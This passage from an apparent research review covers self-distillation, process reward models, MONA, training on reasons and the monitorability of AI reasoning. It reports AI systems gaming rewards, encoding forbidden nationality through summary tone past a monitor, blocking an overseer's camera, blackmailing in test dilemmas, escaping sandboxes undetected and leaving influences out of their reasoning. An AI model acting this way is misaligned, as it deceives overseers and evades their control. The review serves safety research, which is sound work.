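The student can't change the first part, which measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the hidden solution. The second part is zero when q = p̄, so the best student matches the teacher's average, at least under forward KL without the cap. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the corresponding result for agents that imitate an expert that has extra information.

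An average of good choices can be a bad choice. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and looking behind them first costs 0.1. The best policy without extra information is to look and then open the right door, for a return of 0.9. A teacher that knows where the prize is opens that door immediately:

| | Open left | Open right | Look first | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
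| Teacher, prize on the left | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Teacher, prize on the right | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Student that learns the average | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Best policy for the student | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

The student learns to guess because the teacher never needed to look.

Weihs and colleagues give a harsher example with four doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2. An expert that knows which door gives 2 always opens it. Its imitator can't tell which door that is, so it picks among the three at random and gets −2/3 on average. Reinforcement learning afterward may not fix this, since the agent would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

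*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a second error, in which the imitator treats its own guess as evidence. In this version, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert always opens the prize box, so in the training data an opened box always contains a prize. The imitator picks a box at random and is then certain that it holds the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

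The source of the training text therefore matters. Traces from an informed teacher have this flaw. When the student writes the attempts, half of them open the wrong door, and the teacher's scores for what comes next average to the correct 50%. Training on the student's own attempts can fix the overconfidence, but the student still doesn't learn to look. The reward in π-Distill could favor looking, but only if some of the teacher's traces include it.

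In mathematics, unlike in the door problem, the question determines the answer. But for a network that can't multiply 12 by 34 in one pass, writing out 48 and 360 serves the same purpose as looking does in the door problem, and a teacher with 408 in its prompt can skip it. The averaging result then applies to all the problems that the student can't tell apart at that point. This extension is an inference, but it predicts a specific harm, that the teacher's scores will discourage the steps that only the student needs.

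### How much the solution adds

An improvement over the original model doesn't prove that the solution helped. Most of these experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can write a long block of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. A common setup pairs a teacher in thinking mode with a student that answers directly, so the teacher would have an advantage even without the solution.

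In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the two advantages. They assembled 5,319 problems, each with six versions of its solution that all ended in the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on a subset, then tested it in thinking mode on 384 other problems, on which it had scored about 80% before this training.

| What the teacher had besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
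|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key points in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A clean solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the full trace | 841 | 2.54 |
| The full trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training without any solution produced 58% of the largest gain, and a wrong answer worked about as well as no answer. The clean solution added 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. With six versions to compare, at least one was fairly likely to look good by chance. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for this.

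The content of the solution still had some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the clean solution with one of equal length from another problem, accuracy fell by 1.95 points. Replacing the key points in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.15 points. Both differences remained significant after correction for the two tests, but each comes from a single training run. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version tested scored below the original model.

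The kind of attempt the student trained on mattered more than which version of the solution the teacher saw. When Zhang and colleagues had the student train on long attempts in thinking mode instead of short direct ones, the gains turned into losses whether the teacher saw the bare answer, the clean solution or the full trace. The cause is unclear because the long attempts also used a different style of reasoning, and the training loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

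### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a different problem with its solution, and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the problem at hand. Averaging their results over three mathematics competitions gives these accuracies:

| Model | Before training | Teacher had the right solution | Teacher had another problem's solution |
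|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

In the two larger models, teacher and student both responded directly, so thinking mode can't explain the gains. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a worked example changes how the teacher continues a text, and that the student learns this behavior.

Not every addition to the prompt had this effect. Adding physics solutions lowered accuracy and led to endless repetition. With only the answer added, Qwen3-4B ended up less accurate than it started, and with nothing added, its accuracy fell to about 1%. A teacher with the same information and mode as the student should give the same probabilities and leave the student unchanged, so some other difference between the two prompts must have caused this collapse. The method is evidently sensitive to details unrelated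 to the solution.

Li and colleagues found that solutions of any kind helped less when teacher and student used the same mode. With short training attempts, accuracy across five models rose by 0.9 points when the teacher was given the right solution and fell by 0.7 when it was given an unrelated one. With longer attempts, accuracy fell by 1 point in both cases. They also tested wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher had correct whole-number answers, and to 42.2% when a fixed rule had made every answer wrong. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with both right and wrong answers.

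Some reported gains came from testing on the training problems. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reexamined a variant for programming in which the teacher is given a successful attempt and any error messages. The original evaluation had used the same problems as training, with additional test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models on those problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. On new test cases for the training problems, self-distillation had raised accuracy by about 17 points or more, so the models had learned those particular problems.

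### Whether the teacher's scores favor better steps

The central assumption for step supervision is that a teacher with the solution can tell good steps from bad ones. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this assumption in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The teacher could use the solution. On problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts, it succeeded 41% to 64% of the time with the solution and at most 3% without it. When it continued attempts that already contained an error, the solution raised its success rate by 22 to 26 percentage points. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked it whether such partial attempts were correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones. A teacher can get from a failing attempt to the right answer by starting again from the solution in its prompt, without finding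 the mistake. This weakens the argument that explaining a solution is easier than finding one, because the student needs a teacher that can judge the student's own steps.

They then examined the scores that training uses. Starting just before a known error, the student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens each. One rule picked the continuation to which the student gave the highest probability. The other picked the one whose probability rose most when the teacher had the solution. The researchers completed each chosen continuation four times and counted the correct results.

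| Model | Student's choice | Choice by privileged scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.4% | 63.1% | +5.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7% | 74.3% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | −1.17 |

The difference was statistically reliable only for the smallest model, and on a second set of problems it was not reliable for any model. The privileged scores therefore did not measurably help the larger models choose their next steps.

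Adhinarta and colleagues analyzed self-distillation's gradients and proved that an ideal teacher would push the student's weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the correct answer. In practice, self-distillation's updates on Qwen3 models were less aligned than GRPO's with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems, and often pointed away from it.

The solution can still be a useful training signal. When teacher and student both use thinking mode and have the same prompt, the teacher produces no update unless it also sees the solution, so any gain must come from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found that standard self-distillation lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points in this setting. A modified method, Purified OPSD, discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution, and it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This fits the averaging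 argument, since the discounted part is what the student is least able to reproduce.

### Showing the teacher less

If the information gap causes harm, a teacher that sees less might teach better. In a grid-world search task, Weihs and colleagues found that students did best with teachers whose view was closest to their own.

*Is More Privileged Information Better?*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to mathematics. A separate model converts each solution into structured guidance that lists the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of operations with their results, but leaves out the final answer. Giving the teacher this guidance instead of the full solution raised average accuracy over three competitions from 41.1% to 43.1% for the 1.7B model, from 61.7% to 64.3% for the 4B model, and from 63.6% to 65.4% for the 8B model.

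These gains of about two points are promising but uncertain. The researchers reported the stage of training that scored highest on the test itself for each method and competition, which inflates all the results. At 1.7B parameters, the spread between training runs was as large as the gain. Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows no clear advantage for outlines either, with 2.80 points for the key points and 3.10 for the clean solution.

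Another option is to replace the outside solution with one the student wrote. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) have the model attempt each problem several times. The teacher receives the shortest correct attempt and scores the beginning of the longest wrong one. Combined with GRPO, this method reached 65.6% with Qwen3-8B, 1.6 points above GRPO alone and 0.8 above self-distillation from reference solutions. Reference solutions worked better overall in the smaller models, perhaps because those models' own correct attempts were less reliable guides.

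### Fewer second thoughts

From the two-door example, we would expect training to discourage checking, since a teacher with the solution has little reason to express doubt. Adhinarta and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which this happened. The teacher's text lacked expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "perhaps", and training on the teacher's scores shortened the student's reasoning and made it worse at correcting mistakes.

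Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher on average gave words such as "wait", "but" and "check" a lower probability than the student did at the places where the student had written them. This held for all six versions of the solution, and for both short and long attempts.

The effect on the student's text depended on the teacher's mode. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's direct responses contained "wait" before training. This fell to 18.2% after training with a teacher that had the solution and also responded directly, but rose to 47.0% when the teacher used thinking mode, so the style of thinking mode can outweigh the influence of the solution.

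It is less certain that losing these words causes the drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found the pressure against them both in the setup where accuracy rose and in the one where it fell. When they removed or reduced the training loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy did not improve. But removing a penalty is a weak intervention, and counting words is a crude measure of reconsideration, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything or change course without using any of these words.

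### What the studies reveal about the internal process

The 2026 audits measured behavior, including accuracy, response text and token probabilities. The gradients that Adhinarta and colleagues measured show which way training pushes the weights, but not how the hidden states change as a result. Qiu and Agarwal cite one method that involves hidden states, Privileged Hidden Flow. It trains the student with an added loss for matching how those states change, but doesn't test how the student reaches its answers. None of these results comes from activation patching, so the evidence for or against a new internal mechanism is indirect.

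The indirect evidence mostly suggests that self-distillation helps the model use abilities it already had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the largest gains came on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Ichihara and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B with other problems' solutions raised its average accuracy but slightly lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 12 attempts. Qiu and Agarwal repeatedly trained models on questions the models had failed in 16 direct attempts. Afterward, the models answered at most 7% of these questions correctly when responding directly, but 62% to 78% in thinking mode. This training lasted at most about 30 updates, so a longer run might have achieved more.

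Qiu and Agarwal also trained students to imitate verified corrections of their own errors. The students became better at predicting corrections on problems they hadn't trained on, but when they had to continue from an error by themselves, they recovered less often than students trained with ordinary self-distillation. The test used only 20 to 25 problems per model, and the original model could already solve most of them. But unlike the training loss, it distinguishes between predicting a corrected step and producing one when needed.

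## Rewarding steps: what process-based oversight can rely on

Self-distillation compares a student's attempt with a teacher's probabilities. Reinforcement learning with step rewards also starts from the student's own attempt, but a scorer gives each step a number. Process-based oversight means supervising an AI by judging how it works instead of judging its results. Much of the hope for it depends on such scores.

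### What a step reward depends on

The usual scorer is a process reward model, a language model that has learned to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the reward for step *s*ₜ of a solution to problem *Q* as

rₜ = p(*s*ₜ contains no error | *Q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

and the score of the whole solution as the product of its step rewards. If the model gives 0.99 to "12 × 4 = 48", 0.98 to "12 × 30 = 360" and 0.05 to "48 + 360 = 418", the solution scores about 0.05. An outcome reward model instead learns only from whether final answers are right.

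*MM-PRM* (2025) describes three ways to label steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which gives good labels but is slow and expensive. In Monte Carlo estimation, which is automatic, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Monte Carlo tree search also samples completions, but uses a search to decide which steps to sample from.

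Monte Carlo labels still depend on the outcome, because they score a step by how often completions from it reach the correct answer. Suppose the reciting model from the first section writes "12 × 4 = 58" and still gives the correct answer, 408, every time. The false step would get a perfect label. The method therefore works worst on models whose answers don't depend on their written steps.

To train on step scores, a developer has the model write solutions and then makes the well-scored steps more likely. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the weights move in the direction

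E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(*s*ₜ | *Q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to a step and Gₜ is the reward credited to that step, usually its own reward plus all later ones. As with the imitation loss in the first section, hidden states affect this expression only through the probability of the text, so the gradient favors any computation that produces approved text.

### Choosing solutions and training on the scores

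A step scorer can pick the best of several finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them, or it can supply rewards for training that model. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of grade-school problems.

To train the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one. They measured the share of wrong answers and, among solutions with right answers, the share with at least one faulty step.

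| Training | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
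| Imitation, then outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models that learned from right answers alone gave nearly as few wrong answers as those that imitated worked solutions, but they wrote more faulty steps. One solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

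Most of the improvement in the steps came from selection by process reward, which cut the rate of faulty steps from 11.4% to 3.5% with the same imitation-trained model. Further training on the scores didn't lower the rate. These rates are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and depend on how the researchers treat disagreement between raters. For the last row, the range is 0.5% to 7.1%.

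Training on process-model scores lowered the model's error rate on answers from 41.1% to 34.4% when it wrote a single solution without any selection. But training on right answers alone brought it to 35.0%, so the step scores added little to accuracy. The training procedure also limits what this experiment can show about the model's internals. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The step scores only determined which text it imitated, and the loss was the same imitation loss used to train the maze models.

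The labels also don't distinguish the summing model from the reciting model in the case where they would differ. After writing 58 for 12 × 4, the summing model answers 418 and the reciting model answers 408. Under the annotation rule, both continuations count as incorrect because they follow a mistake. A reward for the final answer would favor 408, which the model reaches by ignoring the written step. Neither kind of reward teaches the model to follow a written step that is wrong.

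The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human labels for steps more often (85%) than the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps. In other areas, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

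*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the OpenAI announcement in the first section, used harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4 and far more human labels. Annotators judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

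The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, whose annotators concentrated on convincing solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, with labels from the large process reward model instead of human annotators. Step labels still produced the better reward model at every amount of data.

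OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But the researchers deliberately did not train the solution-writing model on the scores, so their results provide no evidence about what such training does to a model's reasoning.

### Step scorers in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since applied step scorers beyond school mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains one for systems that look up documents while they reason. The scorer rates each step on whether it is logical and supported by the retrieved passages. The scores guide a search through possible solutions, and the search supplies pairs of better and worse steps for training. *BioPRM* (2026) assesses each step of a laboratory protocol, classifies any errors, and assesses the protocol as a whole.

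*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically generalize poorly to mathematics harder than the standard training sets and do worse than a general language model prompted to criticize each step.

A weak scorer does more damage in training than in selection. In selection, its mistakes matter if one of the available solutions happens to exploit them, but training on its scores makes such solutions more common. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a process reward model's output can exploit its systematic flaws without reasoning any better. It uses a verifier to control when step-level rewards apply during GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the maze experiments.

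*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks. Its models compose solutions from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks every step against those types. This removes the flaws of a learned scorer, but a step can pass the type check and still be wrong. For example, if a step should return 48, a check that requires only a whole number would also accept 58.

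The same paper notes a further difficulty with agents, which are models that act through tools. It is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate its value from the eventual outcome. The step reward then becomes an indirect outcome reward, as with Monte Carlo labels. Jia and colleagues' theorem on outcome and process supervision suggests that such estimates can train a model to perform well, but that is a different aim from training it to work in an approved way.

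### Two versions of process-based oversight

The broader idea is older than these experiments. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2022 blog post by Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organization Ought, that used the distinction between process and outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which learn from a judgment of their actions rather than from results.

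One argument for judging process is practical. Nobody can train a model to give good advice on economic reform by waiting decades for the results, but experts can judge a step in the analysis today. The safety argument is that any measure of results is imperfect, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. For example, an assistant that learns from users' total satisfaction might steer them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in users' preferences can't raise the rating of the action that caused it.

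These arguments can lead to two different designs. In one, developers build the system so that it actually carries out each approved step. To answer whether a patient should take iron supplements, one component might find the relevant trials, a second might extract their results, and a third might judge their reliability before a program combines the outputs. Each component receives only what the previous one passed on. A multiplier built this way would have one component that returns 48, another that returns 360, and a calculator that adds them. If somebody replaced 48 with 58, the system would have to answer 418, so developers know its causal structure without patching any hidden states. The same design works for actions, as when an agent drafts an email, a person approves it, and a program sends exactly that text.

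In the other design, a single network learns to show steps that people approve, then gives an answer. It still has access to the whole problem and can reach the answer without using those steps. Oversight depends on training to shape the internal process only in this design. Uesato and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a model's written reasoning need not represent its internal reasoning "except in strictly modular approaches".

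As with knowledge transfer, dividing a system into modules doesn't show the overseer what happens inside each component. The overseer can read the email that a network drafts, for instance, but may not be able to tell from it why the network proposed that email.

Modularity is also hard to keep. Developers can usually improve results by training all the components together on the final outcome, but the messages between components may then stop meaning what they appear to mean. Image recognition and language processing both moved from hand-designed stages to single networks trained end to end. Reusing one well-made component across many systems lowers costs, however, which gives developers a reason to keep systems modular.

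### MONA: limiting how far ahead rewards reach

A step reward doesn't stop a model from learning to use early steps to gain rewards later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for an action includes all the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

An action that makes a later reward easy to obtain therefore becomes more likely, even if the overseer doesn't understand how it helped. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, cuts off the later terms and adds an approval score:

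Gₜ = rₜ + aₜ

The approval aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing its results. The model can still learn actions that help much later, if the overseer can see in advance why they should.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under the MONA objective, an agent has an incentive to influence its action's immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, because approval remains part of its reward.

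The MONA paper tested the idea in three settings. In the first two, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the same step rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step also reinforced the steps before it.

- **Writing code.** The model first wrote tests for a programming task, then code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness, not whether they tested the whole task. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and code that exploited them. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
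- **Deciding on loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Ordinary training achieved nearly perfect decisions with almost no penalties. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
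- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. The fully myopic agent didn't.

To find out how the ordinary loan model succeeded, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications. MONA's accuracy hardly changed, but the ordinary model's dropped sharply. It had used the tone of its summaries to convey the applicant's nationality, which was forbidden information, to the decision step. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the Welsh applicant's finances as showing a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and the English applicant's as leaving very little disposable income.

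This result shows a limit of the modular design. The decision could depend only on the rewritten text, so the written step was part of the process. But the text also carried information that neither the monitor nor an ordinary reader would notice, much as concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are named after. To rule that out, the overseer needs to know both that the system uses a step and what information the step carries.

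An accident suggests that the monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded the information indirectly, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before training began. Even so, penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can change the text more than the behavior.

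MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the approval score came from the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone. Farquhar and colleagues exclude Monte Carlo labels from MONA because they also score a step by what a model achieves from there.

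None of this requires a claim about hidden states. The theorem is about what training rewards, and the loan test involves changing an input and observing the decision. MONA doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue a plan over many steps, because the model might have acquired that tendency from other training or from a goal that happened to earn approval. It also doesn't address single bad actions. For instance, the coding model could write a program that lists the expected output for each test.

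### What step-by-step approval costs

The overseer's judgment limits what such an agent can learn, perhaps severely. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to treat its steel. The overseer can't tell whether this is a good question without knowing much of the design so far. Confirming that the proposal is sensible isn't enough, because thousands of sensible-looking proposals would do nothing for the project. If the agent learns only from approval, the overseer has to identify the useful one when scoring them. In the worst case, checking a step takes as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

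Decisions about gathering information are even harder to judge. An AI might ask to buy a $225 laser-safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Since training rewards the requests that look best to the overseer, the AI may learn to report uncertainty that it doesn't have.

Some strategies are good for reasons no overseer would see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder.

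The replies are strongest on the airplane problem. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, the agent can explain its proposal, and other AI systems can help look for flaws. An overseer can also correct many mistakes one step later. If an agent booking a table opens the menu page by mistake, the overseer can approve going back. In the grid world, even quite noisy approval produced the intended behavior once the agent optimized over a longer horizon. But a longer horizon also made the agent more likely to block the camera, so it performed better but was somewhat less safe.

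These tasks had two steps or a few moves, so they don't show how approval would work in a project as long as designing an airplane. How much is lost by using approval instead of outcomes also depends on whether the outcomes can be measured. In board games, the outcome is easy to measure and hard to fake, so giving it up has only downsides. When a policy's effects take decades, someone has to predict them under any method. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for models whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

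These replies don't resolve the laser example, because there the overseer needs a fact about the AI itself. So even in a system that executes every approved step, some approvals depend on the model reporting its own state honestly, and step scores alone can't ensure that it does.

A deeper objection is that the agent may develop long-term goals even if training never rewards them. Predicting consequences helps the agent predict what an overseer will approve, and in doing so it may come to prefer some consequences over others. Acting on those preferences would earn approval as long as they agreed with the overseer's, but could lead to very different behavior in a new situation. Limiting the horizon weakens the incentive for harmful plans but offers no way to detect such preferences.

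### Training on reasons

If scoring a model's steps can't fix its motives, training it on good reasons might do more. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

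The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas, all of which avoided the harmful action, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the model's ethics and values openly instead of just avoiding the harmful option. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

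The "difficult advice" training set resembled the test even less. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them, so the model never takes an action of its own. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior.

This is better evidence of a general change than success on the training format would be. We would not expect a model that had only learned to write ethical explanations for users to behave differently as an agent. The effect also seems to last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

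It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The most important stage in preparing the advice set was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution. The model misbehaved in 19% of cases without this stage and about 1% with it. But rewriting can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would keep every recommendation the same and swap the reasons between examples, as the maze researchers did with search traces.

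Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to use the written reasons when it decides. They think the misbehavior came largely from gaps in safety training, which left the model to continue the scenario as if it were a story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on reasons may therefore strengthen the model's general character, which would improve both its actions and its explanations.

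The reasoning in these datasets was the explanation shown to users. The researchers had turned off the longer reasoning that Claude can write before it responds, and they didn't test whether changing an explanation would change the action. Their results show that text about reasons can change behavior in unfamiliar situations, but not which internal process produces the change. The researchers caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere, and that the method wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

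Training directly on the test format is risky because good scores on a familiar test can hide misbehavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on artificial dilemmas and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

### How far people can rely on visible reasoning

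Overseers also use written reasoning after training, to catch a model that is about to do harm. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system as monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For this purpose, the written reasoning only has to reveal enough about harmful plans, not give a complete account of the internal process.

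For now, reasoning traces and logs often reveal misbehavior. In recent incidents, AI systems that pursued unauthorized goals, such as hacking other companies, left significant evidence in them, which made the behavior much easier to notice (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*).

This advantage is shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that AISI's tests of new models show many of the properties that make monitoring possible weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

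According to the depth argument in the first section, a model has to carry out a long enough calculation partly in its text. As models do more within their hidden states, fewer tasks are long enough to require this. A monitor may therefore no longer be able to assume that the model needed the written steps to reach its answer.

Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but sustaining this over tens of thousands of words is still difficult. Because the researchers explicitly asked for the omissions, the test doesn't show how often models hide things unprompted.

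Another AISI experiment indicates what oversight would be like without access to a model's reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

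## Training and testing for faithful reasoning

Written reasoning is useful for oversight if it reports how the model got its answer, even if the overseer would object to the method. Step scores instead reward steps that look valid. The reciting model from the first section gets 408 from a rough estimate and a last digit, so a faithful account of its method would read "about 400, ending in 8, so 408". A process reward model would probably score that as an invalid derivation and give a higher score to "48 + 360 = 408", which the reciting model didn't use. Training on step scores can therefore make written reasoning less faithful, by teaching a model to describe an approved method instead of the one it used.

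Training could close the gap between text and computation from either side. It can change the text to describe the existing computation, or change the computation so that the answer depends on the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
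- Completeness: for someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The reciting model's trace meets the first two requirements, because its last number always matches the answer, but not the third.

A trace can meet all three and still omit what decided the answer, so omissions need a separate test. Macar and colleagues' transplanted traces, for example, did not mention the hints that influenced them.

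### Hints that models use but don't mention

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint toward some answer. They count how many reasoning traces acknowledge the hint in the cases where it changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them.

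*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than faithful ones. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the acknowledgment rates modestly, then stopped helping. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

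Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did.

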